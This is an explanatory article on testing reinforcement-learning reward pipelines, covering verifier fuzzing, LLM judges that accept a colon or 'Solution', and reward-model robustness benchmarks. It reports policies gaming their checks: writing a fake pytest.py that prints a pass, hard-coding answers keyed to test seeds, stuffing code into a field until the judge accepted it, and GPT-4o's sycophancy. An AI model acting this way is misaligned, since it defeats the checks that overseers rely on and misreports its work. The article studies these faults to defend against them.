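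The gap that remains after the equality check passes may still harm training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared vLLM with an engine that matched the trainer exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with vLLM, while the matched run reached 0.753. In a GRPO experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and a recomputed denominator, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the KL estimates based on the recomputed ratio stayed nearly flat. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward from matching the engines, though that run lasted only 50 steps.

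Using the sampler's probabilities as the denominator has its own drawback, because clipping then also acts on numerical error. Jiang cites a run by the company Fireworks in which the divergence between the engines was only about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. Li and colleagues take the clipped ratio against π_old and correct for the engine difference separately. Their ratio passes the movement check because they recompute π_old with the sampler's weights, whereas Pan's learner used its own newer weights.

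### Seeds, batches and normalisers

Pan found three more faults in the same comparison, and in each case the quantity in the logs looked right.

The launch script stored extra options in a variable, including the seed that sets the order of the training problems. When a run used truncated importance sampling, the script overwrote the variable and lost the seed. Three runs labelled with different seeds therefore saw the problems in the same order. Their scores of .763, .776 and .770 still differed because sampling is random, so a check for distinct results would have passed. An automatic check can compare the prompt IDs in the first few batches. They should differ between seeds and match between methods with the same seed, and the check needs to test both. The tests in verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* run training twice and compare the reward curves. This shows that a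 run is repeatable, but code that ignores the seed is repeatable too. After Pan restored the seeds, the SAN methods' average lead at the 64-update interval shrank to 0.9 points.

The replay queue was part of a separate single-GPU trainer, where each update was meant to use a batch generated 32 updates earlier. Until the queue was full, the code returned the oldest batch it had, so the first 33 updates all trained on the same 48 responses. The logged age of the data still rose from 0 to 32 as planned. A property test can feed the queue numbered dummy batches and require that no number comes out twice. With any delay of at least 1, this test would have failed at the second update. In the real runs, the reward under truncated importance sampling fell to zero only after update 50, although the repetition had ended at update 33. With a new batch for every update, the reward reached .70.

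The last fault was in two variants of SAN. Pan's draft described a loss equal to the advantage times a quantity divided by a frozen copy of itself, but the code divided by something else. Comparing the coded loss and its gradient with the equation, as in the KL tests, would have exposed this. So would a simpler test. A quantity divided by its own copy is 1, so the loss as described must equal the advantage whatever the token probabilities, and the coded losses fail that check. The fault left the measured accuracies unchanged, but it meant that Pan's comparison of the variants changed two things at once.

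Pan turned these lessons into a seven-item checklist. Four items cover the faults above: log the ratio against the policy that generated the data, compare the full configuration of every run, count distinct batches, and test each loss against its equation. The other three are to find where each baseline becomes unstable, to report differences seed by seed, and to check every claim in the paper against the code and logs. Pan found all four faults through that last check, reading launch scripts and logs line by line.

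## Fuzzing the programs that grade answers

The tests described so far take the reward as given and check what the training code does with it. An RLVR verifier is often an ordinary program, so an engineer can call it on any response. The engineer may not know what reward an arbitrary response deserves, but can easily write two responses of which one is clearly better and check that the better one does not score lower. (For a learned reward model, it is often harder to say which is better.) Generating thousands of such pairs and running the verifier on them is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed.

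### Buggy and strict verifiers on the same answers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic problems, short Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program, such as a calendar, written in a structured format called JSON. For each kind of task, Ray wrote one verifier with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them. The buggy arithmetic verifier took the first number in a response as the answer. The buggy tool-call verifier checked only that the required fields were there. The buggy code verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that printed the expected text. Ray then altered answers in known ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer or repeating a field, and ran both verifiers on the results.

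Over ten random seeds, the buggy verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematical answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. Ray also added the repairs one at a time and counted the wrong answers that still got through:

| Task | Before repairs | After each repair, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | require a marked final answer: 28; reject contradictions: 28; compare numbers tightly: 0 |
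| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | check the tool's name: 374; check the values: 187; reject extra fields: 124; reject repeated fields: 62; allow no text around the JSON: 0 |
| Code | 55 of 100 | ignore printed output: 26; add hidden tests: 0 |

These numbers depend on the order in which the checks were applied. The check for contradictions removed nothing, but the rule about marked answers may have already removed any contradictions.

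The zeros for tool calls and code are also limited evidence, because those two sets contained no correct answers and a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. Similarly, jsonschema, an open-source tool that checks the structure of JSON data, accepted none of the 80 wrong tool calls Ray ran through it, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore reports coverage, the share of responses that a verifier can parse, alongside the error rates. A separate set of 20 programs included four correct ones. The strict verifier accepted exactly those four, and the buggy one accepted all 20.

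Most of these bugs were planted and the tasks were toys, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real verifiers fail. Ray's test of two existing mathematics checkers is more informative. The open-source tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. This is a bug under Ray's rules, which require a marked answer, but it might not be under another project's. A checker built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. Both tools accepted all 40 correct answers, though the SymPy checker's narrower format could make it reject correct answers in notations that Ray did not include.

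Ray also checked how easily an optimiser finds the bugs. A search that sampled answer templates and kept the high-scoring ones earned an average reward of 0.967 from the buggy mathematics verifier, while only 15.4% of its answers passed the strict one. The templates came from a fixed pool that already contained the exploits, so the experiment doesn't measure how soon a language model would invent them.

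### Four relations for a verifier

Metamorphic relations need no strict verifier, only a correct answer and some known ways of changing it:

```
for random problem with correct value v:
    y = response that gives v in the working
        and again as the final answer
    assert reward(y) == 1
    for a in other notations for v:
        assert reward(y with final answer a) == 1
    for w in wrong values:
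        assert reward(y with final answer w) == 0
    for s in ["", " ", ":", "Solution", "Thought process:"]:
        assert reward(s) == 0
```

The test requires exact rewards because a verifier that gives every response the same score would satisfy the rule that a better answer must not score lower. The test changes only the final answer and leaves the correct value in the working. If it changed both, a verifier that reads the first number instead of the final answer would reject the response and pass the test.

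**Equivalent notation should get equal reward.** *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a scorer that broke this rule. Greek writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500 and three and a half as 3,5. The scorer deleted commas and parsed the rest as an English number, so 17.500 became 17.5. One model wrote six answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the scorer marked five of them wrong although they were right. The scorer could also accept a wrong answer, because 3,5 becomes 35, which could match the expected answer to a different problem. The researchers found the fault only when they reread the scorer before using it as a reward. Tests written in English notation would never have found it, so the generator has to produce numbers as the target language writes them. The verifier also needs to be given the language, since 17.500 is a valid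 way to write seventeen and a half in English.

**Corrupting a correct answer should lower its reward.** Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied this relation to the graders of 40 scientific tasks. Rajan made 780 wrong versions of the tasks' reference outputs by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or inserting NaN ("not a number"). Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong version. Four accepted outputs that were further off than the task's stated precision allowed. The last one accepted a table in which NaN had replaced the locations of the optimum, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

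An AI agent that Rajan told to cheat had failed on all four of the loosely graded tasks it finished. Attackers look for shortcuts, but corrupting answers also exposes tolerances that are too wide and fields the grader never reads. One grader accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. Rajan left that grader unrepaired because someone who knows the field has to decide how much error the method may have.

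**An empty or content-free response should get no reward.** For a program that compares numbers, this check mostly tests error handling, such as what happens when the parser finds no answer. The check matters more when the verifier is a language model.

**Printing the expected output without computing it should earn no reward.** If a function is supposed to add two numbers and a visible test expects 5, the response `print(5)` should get nothing. A function that always returns 5 should also get nothing, and a test can detect it by choosing new inputs and computing the expected results with a reference solution. Real training data contains more elaborate versions of this trick. Rajan examined 873 patches that differed from the reference fix but had passed their tests and so entered a public training set. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report.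 A language model reviewed those and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong. One of the 60 checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

Cheating is harder to rule out when the policy can run commands. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a release gate for such tasks that applies the corruption relation to behaviour instead of numbers. Each grader must score honest solutions 1 and scripted cheats 0. Most of the 40 cheats do the whole task honestly but add one forbidden step, so the grader has to detect that step to score them correctly.

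Ghosh found several holes that the first set of cheats had missed, using trial runs and hostile review. For example, the policy could create a file called `pytest.py` that replaced the real test program and printed a passing result. The repaired grader rejects such files and reruns the checks where the policy's code cannot reach them. In 127 later episodes on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. Ghosh notes that a policy trained against these graders might still find one.

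### Model judges that accept a colon

Some answers vary too much for a program to compare, so developers ask a language model whether the response matches a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct.

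The researchers then tried ten content-free responses, including a single space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 9.7 | 87.0 |
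| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Claude's worst result came when the reply to competition mathematics problems was a single space. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these failures. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Normal responses contain an attempt at an answer, so a test set made of them doesn't show how the judge handles a response without one.

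Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding 20,000 negative examples to its 160,000 training examples. Each negative example was the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled as incorrect. None of the ten test strings was among them. The new judge's agreement with humans was 0.90, so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

The researchers also tried a repair that needs no training, removing the question from the prompt and leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school mathematics then fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable, and for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it raised acceptance on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

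These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the relation is easy enough to test on any judge before training. The test should use the same prompt and settings as the training run, since both can change the verdict. Where the task requires a marked final answer, a few lines of code can also reject responses that lack one before they reach the judge.

A fixed list of short strings will not cover everything a policy might try. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill a text field with increasingly complex code until the judge wrongly accepted it. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the text's style. They also test their verifier by changing correct action sequences in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid.

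### A reward term that received no input

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fuzzed the reward they used to train a model to reason in Greek. The reward had terms for a correct answer, the language of the reasoning, the answer's format, finishing within the length limit, and following an explicit instruction about which language to reason in. The reward code reads the reasoning text by design. The researchers wrote 28 attacks that the reward had to withstand before training could start. These included fluent Greek filler with no calculation, long lists of numbers that might include the correct answer, and English text hidden in code blocks.

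The work exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one, fluent reasoning that computed nothing received full marks. The researchers then changed the reward to count the terms for behaviour only if the reasoning contains an intermediate value other than the answer. They avoided a minimum length because a policy could meet it with more filler. An irrelevant number might still satisfy the new rule.

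A pilot run revealed another fault, which the suite could not catch. The training code called the reward function without the field that holds the language instruction, so the obedience term returned zero for every response without raising an error. A term that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect on GRPO's advantages, so the run was training on a different objective from the one in its description. The attack tests presumably passed because each one supplied the instruction itself, so they exercised the reward function but not the code that calls it.

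The researchers added two checks to the trainer. It now won't start if a run is meant to reward obedience but its prompts contain no instructions. When training ends, it asserts that prompts with instructions reached the reward function. The researchers also store every response with its score on each term, so they can trace a suspicious score to the response that received it.

The check at the start looks only at the prompts, so it would miss a field that gets lost on the way to the reward function. The check at the end covers that case, but only after a run of about 39 hours. Making the same assertion after the first batch with an instruction in it would cost almost nothing. A stricter test would send two responses through the production code, one that obeys the instruction and one that doesn't, and require the obedient one to score higher:

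```
row = load_from_training_data(a prompt with an instruction)
assert production_reward(row, obeys) > production_reward(row, disobeys)
```

The two responses should otherwise be equally good, and the test must not fill in any field by hand. Like the movement check on the probability ratio, the test fails when a quantity that should vary is stuck. It also helps to log how much each reward term varies among responses to the same prompt, because a term that never varies isn't training anything.

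Without these protections, the fault could have led to a false conclusion. In the full experiment, rewarding obedience raised compliance with an instruction to reason in English from 44.8% to 53.9%, while a control run with random rewards ended at 44.1%. If the instruction had been missing, the researchers might have reported that reward does not affect this kind of obedience.

### When a verifier error delays, stalls or collapses training

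Several earlier studies found that verifier errors only slow training, but they mostly flipped rewards at random. Real faults are systematic, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

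| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
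| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the verifier wrongly rejected a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual. The error delayed training but barely lowered the final score.

Training stalled when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50 it accepted almost every response, so nearly all the advantages were zero. The models kept what they had learned but stopped improving.

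The two trigger words had such different effects because different text followed them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly correct solution, but one rewarded for "python" began to write code and then made up the code's output. Training therefore reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers, and performance collapsed.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues measured, before training, whether responses containing a phrase were more or less accurate than average, and then trained models with that phrase as the trigger. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of responses, which tended to be more accurate than average, and training levelled off at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but appeared in less accurate responses, and accuracy fell to 2% as the model repeated its prompt over and over. "Let me verify" also appeared in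 less accurate responses, but in only 5.9% of all responses. The phrase disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts at the start is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct value, or only below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier that allowed errors on both sides, yet the models ended up worse, possibly because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A fault may also have no effect because the model never triggers it. For example, a model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote the trigger word "python" during training.

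A fuzzer's report is more useful if it includes how often the current policy writes the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates this for content-free strings. With one judge, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses stayed below 0.17 per training step, and the researchers decided a training run against that judge was not worth doing.

Checking some answers with a better verifier can help too. Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on one step in ten, which mostly fixed the stalled runs. For the collapsing run, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

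These results all come from planted faults in one arithmetic task, although the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Naturally occurring faults may do less harm. Rajan's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment on short Python problems, found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

### Accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones

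These results suggest that accepting a wrong answer is usually more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, because a policy rewarded for wrong answers may no longer need to solve the problem. When a correct answer is rejected, the policy can learn to express it another way, but it still has to solve the problem.

However, false rejections can change behaviour in ways that an accuracy score doesn't show. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to solve the problems in Chinese without being asked to. If the faulty Greek scorer had been used as a reward, it would have taught a model not to write numbers the Greek way. And a verifier that rejects every correct answer on some topic gives the policy nothing to learn from on that topic.

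Repairing a grader so that it stops accepting wrong answers often makes it reject correct ones. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests that would block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. Ghosh also found honest work that a grader had scored 0. After each repair, engineers should therefore rerun the grader on both the exploit that prompted it and a collection of correct answers that covers as many notations and methods as they can find.

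## Testing whether learned reward models score better answers higher

A learned reward model's score is meaningful only relative to its scores for other responses to the same prompt. If the model gives a short story 1.7, nobody can say whether 1.7 is right, whereas an engineer fuzzing an arithmetic verifier knows what reward each answer deserves. As with a verifier, though, a test can compare two responses to the same prompt, one clearly better than the other, and check that the better one scores higher.

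### Making an answer worse on purpose

A function is monotone if its output never falls when its input rises. Text has no scale from low to high, so the tester has to create an order. One way is to take a good response y to a prompt x, damage it in a known way to get y⁻, and require that

r(x, y) > r(x, y⁻)

The damage could be a wrong date, a missing step in a derivation or an insult in the last line.

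Formal proofs suit this method because a proof checker can confirm that the altered proof is wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) injects errors into correct proofs. In one example, the correct proof derives a < c by passing a < b and b < c to a lemma, and the altered proof passes them in the wrong order. Another example puts a wrong step under a comment that describes the right one.

For prose, which has no such checker, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a language model rewrite a response so that it shows a specified failure but still looks natural, and then grade the rewrite against a checklist. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) paired instructions that look alike but call for different responses, and reward models did much worse than people on this test. Someone should still read a sample of the generated pairs, because an edit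 meant to make an answer worse may improve it, for example by deleting a redundant step. The test would then count the reward model's correct verdict as an error.

The score should also be invariant, meaning that it should barely change when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. CheckList, a tool for testing language software, supports both kinds of test, which *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces back to metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

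A reward model can ignore irrelevant changes without scoring better answers higher, or the reverse. A model that gives every response the same score is invariant but can't tell good answers from bad ones. Another model might rank every damaged answer below its original and still take off two points whenever someone adds a space before a full stop. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the two requirements together. It includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and part of a model's mark depends on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

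### Rewrites that change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 rewrites to test pairs from the original RewardBench and ran ten leading reward models on them. The rewrites include adding quotation marks or extra spaces, introducing typos, paraphrasing the text, and translating it into Spanish and back. The study compared rankings instead of raw scores. Ten quotation marks on each side of a response might fairly lower its score for style, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

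Accuracy fell across the models, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution put its answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one put it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of the original score depended on the answer format.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust model by penalising the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. On the harder chat pairs, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy under rewriting from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety pairs, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy on the rewritten pairs was 73.1%, compared with 75.3% for the model trained without the penalty. A test suite that measured only the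 size of the drop would have counted the safety result as an improvement.

Counting reversed rankings overlooks pairs where the model still prefers the better answer, but by less. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measured the model's confidence in the better response instead:

confidence = σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. The researchers computed how much each pair's confidence changed after a rewrite. They then randomly flipped the signs of these changes many times to see how often chance alone would give an average as large as the real one. A rewrite counts as harmful only if chance is an unlikely explanation and the effect is larger than a set tolerance. Testing 26 models on ten kinds of rewrite takes 260 tests, and about 13 would look significant at the 5% level even if no rewrite had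 any effect. The method therefore also limits the expected share of false alarms.

On chat responses, translation into another language significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Results on mathematics and code were much steadier. Zang and colleagues then took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. The riskier the reward model, the worse the policy trained on perturbed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation is probably stronger than it would be for randomly selected models, because these were chosen from the two extremes.

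### How many pairs a threshold needs

A test that required a learned reward model to score the better answer higher in every generated pair would fail for every model, because a counterexample can always be found. It is more useful to estimate, with a margin of error, how often the model orders a specified kind of pair correctly.

Suppose a team wants to accept a reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly and reject one that manages only 90%. The table shows how often each would pass three possible tests:

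| Test | 90% model passes | 95% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93 of 100 pairs right | 21% | 87% |
| At least 280 of 300 pairs right | 3% | 92% |
| At least 285 of 300 pairs right | 0.1% | 57% |

A hundred pairs are too few, because the worse model passes one time in five. Three hundred are about enough if the pass mark lies between the two models' accuracy rates. The last row shows the rule "at least 95% on the test set", which a team might write without thinking about chance. This rule has a 43% chance of rejecting a model whose true accuracy is 95%. Telling 95% accuracy from 94% with error rates like those in the second row would take more than 5,000 pairs.

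```
wrong = 0
for 300 independent pairs (better, worse):
    if reward(better) <= reward(worse):
        wrong = wrong + 1
assert wrong <= 20
```

The comparison counts ties as errors, so a model that always returns the same score fails. The pairs must also be independent. Ten damaged versions of each of 30 answers give 300 pairs, but these provide much less information than 300 independent pairs, because a model that scores one original answer incorrectly may get all ten pairs containing that answer wrong.

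A model that passes probably orders more than 90% of the pairs from this generator correctly. During training, the policy learns to write whatever scores well, so responses that the reward model overrates become more common, and a team needs to repeat the test on text from the current policy. Even a high test score doesn't guarantee a good result. Malik and colleagues found that performance after RLHF can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

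Pairs labelled by people are also difficult to test with because some labels are doubtful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. It preferred the response people had rejected in 26% of them. A separate language model, asked to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. Some of the 26% may therefore be labelling errors. Constructed pairs avoid most of this doubt but cover only the kinds of damage that somebody thought of.

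### A reversed category inside a good average

If 5% of the test pairs come from one category and the model gets all of them wrong and everything else right, its average is 95%. Published results contain milder cases. RM-Bench, another benchmark, sorts its pairs by difficulty, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many models, including these:

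| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 71.0 | 45.5 | 75.2 | 92.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

Guessing would score 50. The first model scores below that on hard pairs, so reversing its verdicts would improve its score there. This is a partial version of the fault in OpenAI's GPT-2 run. LDL-Reward has a higher average than Nemotron but also scores below 50 on the hard pairs.

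The first model also shows why invariance tests can't replace tests of order, since a reward model can consistently prefer wrong answers. Zang and colleagues found no significant drop in its confidence on chat responses under any of their ten rewrites.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In most categories, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the results published by Malik and colleagues, with 84.1%. A year later, it was still the highest-scoring of the earlier systems that *Skill-RM* (2026) compared on this benchmark. The 84.1% isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs of responses. If the three comparisons within each prompt were independent, a model would need to get about 94% of pairs right to pick the good response out of four 84% of the time.

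The leader's category scores ranged from 98.4% for staying on topic to 66.3% for following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The precise-instructions category has only 160 prompts, so the margin of error is about seven points either way, and the leader's 4.4-point advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro in that category could easily be chance.

Requiring a pass in each of six categories takes 1,800 pairs at 300 per category, and a model that is 95% accurate in all of them would pass all six tests only about 62% of the time. Checking for a reversal takes far fewer pairs. With 20 pairs per category and a pass mark of 15, a model that guesses passes about 2% of the time and a 90% accurate model passes 99% of the time. A team could therefore run the small test on dozens of categories and use the large one only for the few that matter most.

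### Advantages that a small change would reverse

Benchmarks measure errors on fixed pairs of responses, but training depends on the sign of each response's advantage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) calculates how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

Many reward models turn a response into a list of numbers h and compute the score as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights. If the baseline is the group's mean score, the advantage is w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average h. The smallest change in w that brings this advantage to zero has length

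Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

If only w changes, and by less than Δ, the advantage is certain to keep its sign. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.2, but their distances from the group average are 0.5 and 4. Their values of Δ are 0.4 and 0.05, so a change in w one-eighth as large can flip the second response's sign.

The training method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. With ε at 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.15 and the second becomes −0.2. The multiplier is negative when Δ is smaller than ε, so the method discourages a response whose positive advantage is that fragile. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, the resulting policies beat those from competing methods in most settings, as scored by a separate reward model that stood in for true quality.

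The certificate shows that the sign of an advantage is stable, but the sign can still be wrong. If a reward model scores flattering responses much higher than others, a flattering response has a large advantage and may well have a large Δ too, in which case the method leaves the preference for flattery mostly intact.

### Where monotonicity can hold exactly

One part of the pipeline does obey a universal property. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies whether training on a preference for y over z improves the score of y relative to z. For the usual reward model loss, −log σ(m) with m = r(y) − r(z), a small gradient step of size η changes m by about

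η · σ(−m) · ‖∇m‖²

which is never negative. An engineer can test this exactly by taking one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair and requiring m to rise. The test would catch the missing minus sign in the loss that Ziegler and colleagues printed, which no check on the policy's training step could detect. It should look at the difference, because the score of y alone may fall if the score of z falls further.

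A network's design can also guarantee that the reward never falls as a chosen numeric input rises. Suppose the reward depends on t, the number of unit tests passed, and ℓ, the length of the program. Each hidden unit computes max(0, a·t + b·ℓ + c), and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the code forces every a and every output weight to be zero or positive, then for programs of the same length, passing more tests can never lower the reward, whatever the network learns. The b values can be positive or negative, so the reward can still rise or fall with length, though a network this simple cannot learn a reward that peaks at a medium length.

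Free text has no input like t because no word always raises or always lowers quality. Adding "not", for example, makes a true sentence false and a false one true. Developers can have a grader score the text for accuracy or helpfulness and combine the scores with a monotone function. The guarantee then covers only how the scores are combined, so it does not rule out a grader that gives a false answer full marks for accuracy.

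### Lowest marks recorded as the highest

UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-graded responses, has scores of this kind for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following (*Helpful or Safe?*). It also has an overall score with a written critique. In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, opened a public issue about that score, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023). dvsrepo reported that responses with the lowest marks, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10. dvsrepo had read a few hundred responses with a 10, and the critiques described most of them as useless.

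A colleague then ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques of the top-scoring response to each prompt and found about 1,800 responses with a score of 10 and a negative critique. The classifier also made mistakes, such as rating one critique 99% positive when the model was told in it that it had "provided no output".

Comparing overall and component scores could have found the error, depending on the method. A correlation over the whole dataset would probably have looked fine, since only about 3% of the prompts were suspect. For example, the correlation between overall score and how positive the critique was came to 0.35 among top responses with an overall score of at least 5, but −0.60 among those with at least 9.

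A stricter check compares individual pairs of responses. If response A scores at least as high as response B on all four components, A's overall score must not be lower than B's. Suppose B gets 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 3 for honesty and truthfulness, while A gets 4 for everything. If the faulty code gives B an overall score of 10 and A has a 7, the pair fails the check. The check doesn't apply when the components conflict, which is reasonable because *Helpful or Safe?* argues that a single label then has to put one value ahead of another. The check would probably have flagged many of the faulty scores, along with some legitimate disagreements between the critique and the component scores. It would have missed the faulty scores if the component scores had the same fault.

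An even simpler test would have been to plot a histogram of the overall scores, which would have had no 1s if every 1 had turned into a 10.

Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out labels contain the same error and a reward model's preference for the useless answer would be counted as correct. Pairs made by deliberately damaging an answer do not depend on those labels.

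### A thumbs-up reward and sycophancy

In UltraFeedback, the recorded score differed from the grader's own verdict. OpenAI reported no coding error in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o; the fault lay in what the developers had chosen to reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

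The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A monotonicity test for this fault would start with a user who states something false or plans something reckless. It would compare a response that politely corrects the user with one that warmly agrees, and fail if the agreeable response scored higher. The test has to use the combined reward with the weights from the real run. Suppose the main reward deducts 0.3 for the agreeable response and the feedback reward adds 0.5. If the feedback reward has a weight of 0.4, agreeing lowers the combined reward by 0.1. At a weight of 0.8, agreeing raises it by 0.1. Testing each reward separately would give the same results in both cases, because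 only the weight differs.

Revel and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, had already run a test like this in August 2024. They rewrote responses in a more positive tone and found that this often made the reward model's disagreement with human preferences worse. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its standard evaluations and a user trial looked good. The trial was a poor independent check because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

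### Goblins

The fault behind a later OpenAI episode was much harder to foresee. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first clearly noticed after launching GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

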